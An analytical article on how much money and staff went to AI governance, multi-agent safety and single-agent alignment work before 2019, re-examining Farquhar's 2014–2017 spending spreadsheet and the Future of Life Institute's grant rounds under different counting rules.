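# Funding and staffing of AI governance and multi-agent safety work before 2019

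## What is being counted, and why the count is disputed

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Before 2019, a small part of the field worried that AI systems far more capable than any then running might kill people on a huge scale or leave humanity with no say over its own future. The people and organisations who said they were working to reduce this risk make up the AI safety community. The community was small, and a few donors and technology companies paid for most of its work. Critics have since complained that it focused on too narrow a set of dangers. Old budgets, grant pages and staff lists should help settle whether the critics are right, but the result depends heavily on how the spending and staff are categorised.

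### Three kinds of work

Single-agent technical alignment is research on making one AI system do what its designers or users intend. A good example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016 and which the *Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology of the field, ranks as a landmark. Its running example is a single cleaning robot that takes orders from one party. Asked to clean an office quickly, the robot knocks over a vase in its way, because nobody told it that vases matter and nobody can list in advance everything that matters.

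Multi-agent safety work is research on preventing harm from interaction among several AI systems, or among the actors who deploy them. The harms include conflict, threats and failed cooperation. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) starts from a weakness that a single system can have. Designers usually cannot state a goal exactly, so they give the system a measurable proxy. The proxy tracks the real goal fairly well in ordinary cases but less well in extreme ones, and a system that optimises hard ends up in the extreme cases. A second system can trigger this weakness by accident or exploit it on purpose. For example, a purchasing program that rates suppliers by delivery speed may work tolerably well until a selling program detects the criterion and starts sending empty boxes overnight.

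AI governance is work on the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI is developed and used. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, stresses that these institutions include more than governments. He counts efforts to get good ideas adopted as well as research. One of his examples is a 2018 paper by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, on managing competition in AI to make catastrophic accidents less likely. At the time, people often called such work "AI strategy", a broader label for research on how advanced AI might arrive and what governments, companies and others should do about it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, used the still broader term "macrostrategy" for research on which present actions most affect the very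 long-run future. Only part of this research concerned AI.

These kinds of work overlap. Danzig's paper is about competition between the actors who build and use AI, so it could as easily count as multi-agent safety work.

### Who did it, and who paid

In 2014 nearly all the work took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit with a mathematical research programme. By 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), more than 50 organisations had explicit safety programmes, although the field still spent only millions of dollars a year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that had begun giving research grants, brought in many academics. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016.

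Company teams were tiny. Their size is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. AI Impacts estimated that Google DeepMind had three to four FTE safety researchers at the end of 2016, and gave 0.5 to 1.5 for OpenAI and Google Brain. It based these estimates on anecdotes about hiring, without confirmation from DeepMind. Strategy and governance work had one large centre, FHI, along with the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and a few groups just starting up, such as a team at Yale studying the global politics of AI. Most people in those new groups worked for little or no salary.

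Elon Musk gave money that FLI distributed as grants. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and sharply increased its giving from about then. The *Timeline of AI safety* also records a number of gifts to MIRI in 2017 from people who had become rich through a boom in cryptocurrency prices. With so few donors, one donor's preferences could change the shape of the field, and one misclassified grant can distort later measurements of it.

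### The charge of neglect

Critics say that safety researchers pictured one all-powerful AI and so neglected the dangers from many AIs and many actors. Critch and Krueger (2020) give the most precise technical version of this criticism in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They classify situations by the number of human parties and then the number of AI systems, so "single/single" means one person or institution handing a task to one system, and "multi/multi" means several parties and several systems. They say that much of the technical research people cite as relevant to catastrophic risk had dealt primarily with the single/single case.

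Critch and Krueger conclude that a single/single success would soon turn into a multi/multi situation, which single/single research might not equip anyone to handle. Suppose a laboratory builds a powerful system that does just what the laboratory wants. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it. The founders may disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to get this far and never discussed it. The laboratory can make money by selling copies, and rivals have a strong incentive to build their own. As a small example of the problems that could follow, Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to automated trading systems run by competing parties.

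Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, repeat the criticism in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They say safety research has mostly assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, will arrive as a single machine. They think it might instead arrive as a patchwork of programs. In their example, one program coordinates a financial report while a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. Together they can write the report, but none can do so alone, so testing them individually would not reveal the ability. Most of the safety methods the paper lists postdate 2018, however, so it is better evidence that people still make this criticism than of what researchers were doing in 2016.

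Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) make a policy version of this argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They object to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to one person whose conduct went wrong, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, when the real cause may be the pressure on everybody. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Although commentators first blamed the car's vision system, the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jumpy braking would make their vehicle look bad beside competitors', and because they were anxious to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project. Better engineers might have helped somewhat, but they would have faced the same incentives.

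A reader can accept one version of the charge and reject the other. Funding for governance research is directly relevant to the complaint that nobody studied competition at all, but it does not rebut a complaint about technical research.

Defenders reply that these worries were in the literature from early on. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the books that launched the field, discusses multipolar scenarios, in which no single AI or agent takes over the world (LessWrong, *Multipolar Scenarios*). Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Danzig wrote about managing competition. MIRI did a large share of the world's research on "agent foundations", the theory of what agents are and how they make decisions. This research often draws on game theory, the mathematics of bargaining and conflict.

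They also dispute the picture itself, arguing that a researcher may expect a world with many powerful AI systems and still work on one at a time, because someone who cannot get one system to do what he wants cannot manage a thousand. Critch, writing later on his own, concedes much of this. He calls single/single work a good first step and says many alignment researchers, himself included, treat it as a stepping stone. He worries that people stop there, much as AI researchers for years built capable systems and left safety for later.

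The main question is what remains dangerous once each system obeys its owner. Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic view, in which people could then coordinate by ordinary political means, as they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, fourteen years after the scientific discovery. On the pessimistic view, events would move too fast for this, so the technical tools for situations involving many parties must be ready beforehand. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know which view is right, but argue for preparing anyway.

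Citing papers does little to settle the dispute, because a field could produce a handful of good papers on races while spending almost nothing on the subject. Budgets and staff lists are therefore worth examining, whichever side they support.

### The choices any count must make

An award is money promised on a particular date, often for several years, while spending is money used in a given year. For example, FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, and AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. On that schedule, a $100,000 grant counts as $100,000 in 2015 in a table of awards, but as nothing in 2015 and $37,000 in 2016 in a table of spending. Both tables are correct, but mixing one organisation's awards with another's spending gives a meaningless result.

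Regranting, in which a donor's money passes through a second organisation, further complicates the count because even a careful person can count the same dollar twice. For example, Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded a strategy research centre at FHI through FLI. Adding together what the donors gave, what FLI granted and what FHI received would count the same money three times. AI Impacts listed the centre once, under FHI, but warned that its figures might still include other double counting.

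Organisations that do several kinds of work are also hard to count. In 2014, FHI did mostly macrostrategy and a little technical research. Counting its whole budget as AI strategy overstates the spending on strategy, while counting only a share requires guessing that share, as AI Impacts did from the mix of projects. Grants present the same problem. Muehlhauser notes that many of Open Philanthropy's grants with a governance purpose also supported the recipient's other work.

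It is harder to decide whose work to count. AI Impacts included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field identified as AI safety. This excludes near-term AI policy and researchers who worked on auditing or verifying software for reasons other than AI safety. Muehlhauser chose examples of helpful governance work by whether the work improved the odds of a good outcome, regardless of motive, so his criterion includes far more work.

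For multi-agent work the difference could be enormous, because computer scientists had long trained learning programs to compete and cooperate with each other for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Critch, whose scores are by his own account entirely subjective, gave this area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, 5 out of 10 for neglect in 2015, against 9 for agent foundations. He gave it only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to human survival, since he expected companies to use it mainly for deploying fleets of fast-interacting machines. Counting the whole area would therefore fill the multi-agent total with research that Critch, one of the sharpest critics of neglect, thinks would do little good. Classification is debatable even within the safety community. Critch puts agent foundations under situations with a single AI, although it includes game theory, and Critch and Krueger put a research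 direction on programs that can read each other's source code in their single/single chapter. Someone could fairly count both as multi-agent work.

Spending can also change when the number of people does not. AI Impacts very loosely assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads. On that assumption, a person who left a lightly funded non-profit post for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much, while the number of people working on safety stayed the same. Counting heads avoids this problem but can overstate how much work was done in a year. Most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived right at the end of 2016. If four people start on 1 December, a New Year headcount includes all four, but together they worked only four months that year, a third of one FTE.

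To see how much the categories alone can do, imagine an institute that wins one grant of $300,000 for research on the risks of advanced AI. Its budget has three lines:

- $150,000 for a legal scholar who studies what agreement could restrain a race between two AI laboratories;
- $90,000 for a programmer who studies why bargaining programs acting for rival companies fail to reach deals;
- $60,000 for a student who studies how one program can learn what its user wants.

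| Counting rule | Governance | Multi-agent safety | Single-agent alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole grant follows its largest line | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Each line follows its own subject | $150,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Same, but research on races is multi-agent | $0 | $240,000 | $60,000 |

Depending on the counting rule, multi-agent safety gets between none and four-fifths of the grant, even though no spending has been misreported. Anyone using a public grant database with one label per grant has to apply the first rule. The other two rules require a budget, which donors seldom publish. In a field this small, the way a few such grants are counted could determine whether multi-agent work looks modest or absent, so reporting a range is usually more honest than reporting a single figure.

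The cut-off is 31 December 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published an article six weeks later, on 11 February 2019, and thanked FHI and OpenAI for institutional support. Such an article does not count, but any salary paid in 2018 for preparing it does. If the imaginary institute won its $300,000 in December 2018, to spend over the following three years, the full sum counts as an award before the cut-off, but none of it counts as spending before that date.

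## An itemised estimate of spending from 2014 to 2017

In a guest post that AI Impacts published in February 2017, Seb Farquhar estimated that the AI safety community spent $1.75m in 2014, $3.28m in 2015 and $6.56m in 2016, and forecast that it would spend $10.5m in 2017. The post first appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, and FLI paid for the research project behind it.

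He also made his spreadsheet public. Each row is one programme, with a category, a budget for each year and usually a note on where the budget came from, so anyone can recalculate the totals under a different definition. The total for strategy and governance depends mostly on a single row, FHI's macrostrategy budget.

### Where the numbers came from

Farquhar sought the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The spreadsheet has 45 rows and names 33 organisations, although his article refers to more than 50. He may have known of some programmes whose costs he could not estimate. The missing ones are probably small, since every large group the article discusses has a row.

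About 35% of the 2016 total, or $2.32m, is based on conversations and guesses. This covers the three company teams, FHI's macrostrategy budget and the small group at Yale. FLI grants account for another $2.29m, also 35%. Their amounts are public, but Farquhar had to assume when the recipients spent them. MIRI's published budget makes up $1.75m, or 27%, and the rest comes from press announcements and FLI's accounts. For strategy alone, conversations and guesses account for nearly half of the 2016 figure ($0.72m of $1.50m) and all of the 2014 figure. The right person at FHI may well have given Farquhar an accurate number, but he cites no document that readers could check.

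Farquhar's figures for MIRI closely match MIRI's own. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2016) gave budgets of $950,000 for 2014, $1.65m for 2015 and about $1.75m for 2016, and Farquhar used the same figures. MIRI expected to spend between $2m and $2.2m in 2017, and he entered $2.0m. MIRI (2018) put the actual figure at $2.1m, so his forecast was about 5% too low.

The technical total probably includes a small double count. Farquhar gave MIRI a second technical row for its $250,000 FLI grant, worth $0.09m in 2016 and $0.08m in 2017. But MIRI counted FLI's instalments as income, including a final $80,000 that it expected in 2017, and its budget presumably already includes the spending they funded. If so, the technical total is just under $0.1m too high in each year.

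### When the FLI money was spent

Most of the small rows are FLI grants. Farquhar divided Stuart Russell's $342,727 award at Berkeley by year, using a schedule that starts with 37% in 2016, which gave $0.13m for 2016 and $0.11m for 2017. Farquhar warned that the schedule came from aggregate data and would be wrong for individual grants.

The 37% looks like FLI's first round of payments, moved from 2015 to 2016. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), it spent $2.9m in 2015, 89% of it on research grants. That comes to about $2.6m, or 36% of the $7.1m it had awarded. Farquhar entered this money under 2016 because, he explained, grants usually take several months to get through university bureaucracies. Such a delay is plausible, but FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* stated that most projects would start by September 2015 and that funding would last up to three years,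 so recipients probably did some of the work in 2015.

The field's apparent growth depends a good deal on the timing assumed for FLI's grants. On Farquhar's schedule, total spending doubles from $3.28m in 2015 to $6.56m in 2016. If recipients instead spent their grants evenly over three years from September 2015, the totals become roughly $3.8m and $6.4m, a rise of two-thirds. If each instalment counts in the year FLI paid it, they become about $5.1m and $6.3m, a rise of a quarter. Both recalculations keep Farquhar's figures for the Strategic AI Research Centre, the FHI-based centre that FLI funded, because he did not apply his usual schedule to it. Strategy's share of 2016 spending is about 23% on all three schedules, because each schedule shifts FLI's technical and strategy grants in the same way.

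Farquhar seems to have applied the schedule to some spending it did not fit. FLI spent 3% of its $2.9m on outreach and 5% on conferences, or about $87,000 and $145,000. The conference money went mainly on a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The spreadsheet has nothing for either item in 2015, then $0.03m and $0.05m in 2016, which are 37% of the two sums. It therefore appears to spread the cost of a January 2015 conference over 2016 and later years. The sums are small, but their absence from 2015 makes technical work look like a larger share of that year's spending than it was.

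### What the company teams cost

For companies, Farquhar multiplied the number of researchers he had heard about by an assumed $300,000 each. He counted half a researcher at Google Brain, which gave $0.15m. At OpenAI he counted one person full time and half of another, with a question mark, which gave $0.45m. His 2016 figure of $1.00m for DeepMind was based on one existing researcher and three new ones.

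The DeepMind figure is almost certainly too high for 2016, because most of the new researchers arrived late that year. Actual spending was probably closer to the $0.40m that he entered for 2015. He also entered $0.15m for OpenAI in 2015, although OpenAI only announced its existence that December. Both errors inflate the estimate of technical spending.

### Spending by category

Adding up the spreadsheet's rows gives the following, in millions of dollars.

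| Category | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Technical: academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
| Technical: companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical: non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| AI ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
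| Sum of the rows | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.54 | 10.07 |
| Farquhar's stated total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |
| Strategy as a share of the stated total | 46% | 28% | 23% | 20% |

The 2016 sum is $0.02m less than the stated total because the budgets in the rows are rounded to the nearest $10,000. The 2017 gap is too large to be due to rounding.

Strategy spending nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016, but its share of the total halved from 46% because other work grew faster. The field's annual spending grew by $4.81m over those two years, and strategy received $0.70m of the increase, or about 15%. Company teams accounted for $1.60m, academic technical research for $1.21m and MIRI for $0.89m.

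The 46% share for 2014 is also an odd starting point. The whole field that year consisted of FHI, with $0.80m, and MIRI, with $0.95m. Farquhar classed FHI's money as strategy and MIRI's as technical, so the share reflects the relative size of the two organisations more than any donor's view of how to divide the field. He noted that FHI did some technical work that year, but he did not divide its spending between the two categories.

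A few rows also account for most of the change in strategy spending. In 2016 it rose by $0.57m. The Strategic AI Research Centre added $0.37m, seven smaller FLI awards added $0.28m, and the Yale group on the global politics of AI added $0.02m, while FHI's macrostrategy budget fell by $0.10m. In the 2017 forecast, FHI's macrostrategy budget rises from $0.70m to $1.30m, which accounts for $0.60m of the $0.64m growth Farquhar expected in strategy spending. He lists the source for this change only as "Conversation".

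### What counts as strategy

Since only part of FHI's macrostrategy concerned AI, a stricter count could exclude it. That count would also drop the scattered FLI awards that Farquhar filed under strategy, such as a Stanford project on the economic transition to AI and a Cornell project on computational complexity. It would keep only the groups that made AI strategy a continuing programme: the Strategic AI Research Centre, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Yale group.

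| Definition of strategy | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten of Farquhar's rows | $0.80m (46%) | $0.93m (28%) | $1.50m (23%) | $2.14m (20%) |
| Without FHI's macrostrategy row | $0 (0%) | $0.13m (4%) | $0.80m (12%) | $0.84m (8%) |
| Only the three continuing programmes | $0 (0%) | $0.13m (4%) | $0.56m (9%) | $0.63m (6%) |

These percentages all use Farquhar's stated totals for AI safety spending, which include macrostrategy even where the strategy figures exclude it. Excluding macrostrategy from both the strategy figure and the total would raise the 2016 percentage from 12% to 14%.

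The choice of definition changes both the level of strategy's share and the direction of its trend. Between 2014 and 2016, strategy fell from nearly half of the field to less than a quarter on the wide definition, but rose from nothing to about a tenth on either narrow definition. People could use the same spreadsheet to argue, with correct arithmetic, either that strategy was losing ground or that it was just getting started.

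Even the 9% may be too high, because Farquhar counted all of the funding for the Strategic AI Research Centre as strategy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described that funding as a £1m grant for "policy and technical research" to FHI and a Cambridge centre. The actual split is unknown, but if half of the $0.50m for 2016 paid for technical work, the three programmes together come to $0.31m, or about 5% of the field.

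In other places, the spreadsheet may understate the work being done. For the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Farquhar counted only its $100,000 FLI award, so any other money it spent on AI is missing. The Yale group's $0.02m is a guess, and spending figures don't include the unpaid work that such new groups relied on.

There is even less evidence about AI governance in particular. Among the strategy rows, Farquhar gave only the Yale group a subfield other than "AI strategy", labelling it "International relations". Its guessed $20,000 is 0.3% of the 2016 total. FHI and the Strategic AI Research Centre surely did some governance research under the "AI strategy" label too, so 0.3% is not governance's full share, but the spreadsheet does not show how much they did. It also has no category for multi-agent safety work, so the few FLI projects on interacting AI systems are spread across strategy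 and technical research.

### Figures that do not agree

Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his spreadsheet shows an increase from $0.93m to $1.50m, or 61%. The table published with his article has the same two figures, so a later change to the spreadsheet does not explain the difference. He revised the article within days of posting it, and the 20% may be left over from an earlier version. He might also have had the wrong year in mind, since growth from 2014 to 2015 was 16%. The 61% figure is better because anyone can recalculate it from the spreadsheet's rows.

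The forecast for 2017 is $10.5m in the article, about $10.1m when the spreadsheet's rows are added up, and $9.09m in the published table. Most of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that runs courses on reasoning and had trained people in the AI safety community. CFAR had not published a figure for 2017. Farquhar left the category "tbd" in the table, although the total seems to include the roughly $0.03m that CFAR would spend from its FLI grant. For the pie charts he assumed $1m. Adding a full $1m for CFAR brings the table's total to only about $10.1m, and nothing in the spreadsheet accounts for the remaining $0.4m. A later overview of AI safety funding cites about $9m for 2017, which is evidently the table's total.

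The trend in strategy's share of spending depends on which 2017 total is used. With $10.5m, the share was expected to fall from 23% in 2016 to 20% in 2017. With $9.09m, which leaves out a guessed budget for an organisation that mostly taught reasoning skills, it was expected to rise slightly, to 24%. It is safer to treat the share as flat.

Two labels in the published table also seem to be swapped. The table gives $0.16m for ethics and $1.10m for outreach in 2017, while the spreadsheet has the reverse. The spreadsheet is surely right, because the larger sum comes from new programmes at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon on the values and ethics of AI, and Farquhar wrote that there was little dedicated outreach. The swap does not affect the strategy figures.

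Somebody may have edited the online spreadsheet since February 2017, and the surviving copy has no edit history. Apart from the swapped labels and the entry for CFAR, its category sums match the published table to within $0.01m, so any later edits probably did not change the main results, though they could have changed individual rows or notes.

Other writers soon repeated the total without this detail. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) gives the same $6.6m for 2016, but says that funding for AI safety, ethics and policy had almost doubled in three years. Farquhar's figures show that it nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016. A reader who combined the paper's two claims would infer spending of over $3m in 2014, almost twice Farquhar's estimate.

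### Did non-technical work fall behind?

Farquhar concluded that non-technical funding had not kept up with the growth of the field, and he attributed this to a less clear path into such work. He used "non-technical" to mean more than strategy, so a fair comparison also includes ethics, outreach and rationality training. The figures appear to support his conclusion, as technical spending in 2016 was 4.9 times its 2014 level, while non-technical spending was 2.4 times its 2014 level.

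However, the whole gap opened in 2015, when technical spending rose from $0.95m to $2.35m and non-technical spending rose only from $0.80m to $0.93m. Both roughly doubled in 2016. In the 2017 forecast, non-technical spending grows much faster than technical spending, even without the guess for CFAR. By these figures, non-technical spending fell behind in 2015 but was no longer falling behind when he wrote.

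That setback also looks much smaller after some corrections. Half of the 2015 increase in technical spending came from company researchers at an assumed $300,000 each, some of them at OpenAI, which had barely started. The other half was growth at MIRI, which MIRI's own figures confirm. Without the companies, and with FLI's outreach and conference spending put back into 2015, non-technical spending still lagged, growing by 45% that year compared with 74% for technical spending.

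The company salaries need a separate check because Farquhar warned that they might exaggerate growth. The spreadsheet also omits three non-technical awards that FLI made in 2015, on regulating autonomous agents, autonomous weapons and the future of work. Farquhar excluded near-term policy work, and presumably regarded these awards, which total $322,892, as part of it. The table below makes one change at a time to the 2016 figures.

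| Change to the 2016 figures | Strategy | Field total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $1.50m | $6.56m | 23% |
| Add the three omitted FLI awards on his schedule | $1.62m | $6.68m | 24% |
| Hold DeepMind at its 2015 level | $1.50m | $5.96m | 25% |
| Cost company researchers at $100,000 each | $1.50m | $5.49m | 27% |
| Leave out the companies altogether | $1.50m | $4.96m | 30% |

None of these brings the share near the 46% of 2014. Leaving out expensive company researchers raises the 2016 share by seven points, compared with a fall of 23 points, so they explain perhaps a third of the fall at most.

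Partial budgets are harder to correct for. AI Impacts put CFAR's spending at $920,000 in 2015, but the spreadsheet has nothing for CFAR in that year, $0.04m in 2016 (its FLI grant alone) and $1m in 2017. Counting CFAR in full only from 2017 creates a false surge in non-technical spending. If CFAR also spent $920,000 in 2016, and all its spending is counted, the non-technical share is 44% in 2015 and 37% in 2016, compared with 28% and 29% on Farquhar's figures. That would not show that he was wrong about the lag, because CFAR was also running in 2014, for which he gives no figure, and including it there would raise the starting point too. Leaving CFAR out of every year is the cleanest option and also seems to represent the field more fairly, since most of CFAR's work was neither strategy nor alignment research.

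By Farquhar's own definitions, the lag remains after accounting for his caveats, though it was smaller than his totals imply and mostly over by 2016. It disappears if the macrostrategy row is removed, because the strategy category then starts from zero in 2014 and can only gain on technical work. Whether his estimate supports the claim that the field neglected strategy therefore depends on whether FHI's macrostrategy was strategy in the relevant sense. Ideally, that judgment would draw on what FHI's researchers were working on.

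Farquhar gave no estimate for 2018, but he warned that the grants supporting FLI's recipients and FHI would run out that year, potentially leaving a sudden gap. His schedule left 32% of most FLI awards to be spent after 2017, along with about $0.37m of the $1.5m for the Strategic AI Research Centre. MIRI expected to spend around $3.5m in 2018, up from $2.1m in 2017. That $1.4m increase exceeds Farquhar's entire 2017 forecast for strategy outside FHI's macrostrategy row, so his 2017 shares are a poor guide to 2018.

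## The Future of Life Institute's grants, project by project

Farquhar's spreadsheet has no multi-agent category, but readers can build one from the FLI grants it lists. FLI ran two open competitions before 2019 and published a title, an abstract and an amount for each winning project. Readers can therefore judge what each grant was for, and if they disagree with a classification, they can move the project and recalculate the total.

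### Two rounds and their donors

Elon Musk pledged $10m to FLI in January 2015. FLI planned to give away $6m of it in a first round, according to *Future of Life Institute grant*, a write-up by GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. Together these make $7.19m, close to the $7.1m for 37 teams in FLI's annual report for 2015. But FLI's web page on the completed round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5m for 37 recipients. The individual awards, some of which are estimates, add up to between $6.4m and $6.9m. The $7.1m figure may include costs that FLI did not assign to any project. The round's total already includes Open Philanthropy's contribution, so adding it again would count it twice.

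FLI announced the second round in July 2018. The ten awards listed in Ariel Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018) add up to $2,000,036, and FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) also gives $2m and thanks Musk for it. Conn wrote that both rounds came from Musk's original $10m. Without Open Philanthropy's share of the first round, the two rounds total between $7.3m and $7.9m. The remaining $2m or more of Musk's pledge does not appear among the awards of either round.

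### Sorting the 2015 awards

Each award counts in full toward one category, based on its main subject: multi-agent, governance, single-agent technical, or "other", which includes forecasting, training courses and conferences. The single-agent category here is slightly broader than alignment because it includes any technical research on how one system behaves.

An award that fits both multi-agent and governance counts as multi-agent. This favours the category that critics say the field neglected.

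The award to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley counts as single-agent despite its use of game theory. The group proposed to treat the learning of human values as a cooperative game, but the players were a person and a machine. A Stanford project on taxes in a fully automated economy is listed under "other" because it was more about sharing the gains from AI than shaping AI itself.

FLI's announcements and other records give exact amounts for ten of the 37 awards and a combined amount for two more. Readers can estimate the other 25 from Farquhar's rounded entries for 2016 and 2017, which are 37% and 31% of each award. For a University of Padova project, he entered $0.10m and $0.09m. The first figure implies an award of $257,000 to $284,000 and the second implies $274,000 to $306,000, so the award must be between $274,000 and $284,000. For Harvard, the same method gives $177,000 to $203,000,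 which is consistent with the actual award of $200,000 reported by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher David Parkes*.

Using the middle of each range, the 2015 round divides as follows.

| Category | Awards | Estimated amount | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Governance | 4 | $1.89m | 28% |
| Multi-agent | 4 | $0.73m | 11% |
| Single-agent technical | 20 | $3.25m | 49% |
| Other | 9 | $0.82m | 12% |
| Total | 37 | about $6.7m | 100% |

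Others have classified the awards differently. Farquhar filed eight of them under strategy. Open Philanthropy counted six "policy- and strategy-related" projects but did not name them, to avoid harming anyone's reputation. The count of four governance awards is lower partly because it leaves out forecasting grants. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports one such grant of $49,310 from FLI, which paid for a part-time researcher for about a year.

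### Oxford's strategic AI centre

FLI gave four-fifths of its governance money, $1.5m, to Nick Bostrom for the Strategic AI Research Centre. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* described this as the largest grant in the programme. The other three governance awards, worth about $0.39m together, went to projects on legal liability for autonomous agents, human control of AI-driven weapons, and a code of ethics for AI research.

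FLI planned to fund a policy centre before anyone applied. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5m, but it invited centre proposals only on AI policy. FLI wanted these centres to consider, for example, whether anyone could verify that developers were complying with a policy, and whether the policy would stifle useful technology. Bostrom's centre received the maximum. A group studying how AI systems bargain with each other could have applied for a project grant but was not invited to propose a centre, so some of the gap between governance and multi-agent funding comes from how FLI designed the competition.

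The centre's proposal was entirely about policy. The aim was to develop policies for governments and companies well before superintelligent systems became feasible, because policy on earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come too late. The actual work seems to have been more mixed. The Oxford Martin School quoted an FHI staff member who expected the team to include computer scientists and mathematicians. One of the centre's first workshops dealt with international governance and surveillance. Another covered geopolitical strategy but also, in FLI's description, "an enormous array of technical AI control topics". If half the award paid for technical research on single systems, governance's share of the round would fall from 28% to 17%, and the share for single-agent technical work would rise from 49% to 60%.

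### The multi-agent candidates

Harvard's project, *Mechanism Design for AI Architectures*, was based on the premise that many companies, governments and individuals would own huge numbers of AI systems. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result for everyone. A standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by lying about what the item is worth to them. The researchers proposed to look for similar rules for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The proposal fits the definition of multi-agent work well, although two first-year papers that seem to match it are about keeping data private while a program learns from it.

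The University of Michigan's project, *Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System*, is the clearest case of the four. Trading programs already dominated many markets and acted faster than people could react. The researchers planned to simulate markets full of such programs and use game theory to predict which strategies the programs would adopt. They would then look for weaknesses that a program could exploit and ways that strange prices in one market might set off a wider panic. Such a panic would be close to the flash crash that Critch and Krueger later used as their example. The researchers also hoped to design market rules and regulation, so the award could reasonably count as governance too.

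Padova's project was the largest of the four, at about $0.28m, and is harder to classify. Its title, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, suggests several parties reaching a decision together. But the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) described the lead researcher, Francesca Rossi, as studying "how to specify ethical laws through constraints", and the titles of her early papers concern moral preferences and decision-support systems. A system that combines several people's wishes can be dangerous because it handles those wishes badly, even if no other AI system is involved.

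Cambridge's *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents* is doubtful for another reason. The researchers wanted to see whether some AI agents could police others, perhaps by setting traps to catch those that misbehaved. The harm could come from a single badly behaved system, and the other systems would be the remedy. But policing is a way of keeping order in a group, and the researchers also planned to model groups of agents that evolve and adapt. The award was small, between about $48,000 and $68,000, and paid for one year of exploratory work.

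The single-agent column also includes some multi-agent research. MIRI won $250,000 for a proposal with three main parts, one of which was to overcome "obstacles to flexible cooperation in multi-agent settings". FLI's list of papers from the round includes Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). MIRI's award may therefore have contributed as much to the theory of cooperation as some of the awards listed as multi-agent work.

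The Harvard and Michigan awards alone total about $0.39m, or 6% of the round. All four projects and the whole of MIRI's award total $0.98m, or 15%. The table's figure of 11% lies between these, and Padova's award accounts for four of those eleven percentage points.

### Four per cent of the field, eleven per cent of the awards

The same four projects look smaller in Farquhar's spending figures for 2016.

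| Project | Farquhar's category | 2016 spending |
|---|---|---:|
| Harvard, mechanism design | AI strategy | $0.07m |
| Michigan, financial system | AI strategy | $0.07m |
| Padova, collective decisions | Technical AI safety | $0.10m |
| Cambridge, self-policing agents | Technical AI safety | $0.02m |
| Total | | $0.26m |

FLI's multi-agent projects received $0.26m, or 4% of his $6.56m total for the whole field. Their share of FLI's awards is almost three times as high because FLI's round did not include MIRI's main budget, the company teams or FHI's macrostrategy, none of which appears as multi-agent work in the spreadsheet. The true share of the field's spending that went to multi-agent work was probably higher than 4%, since it seems likely that MIRI spent some of its own $1.75m that year on cooperation between agents.

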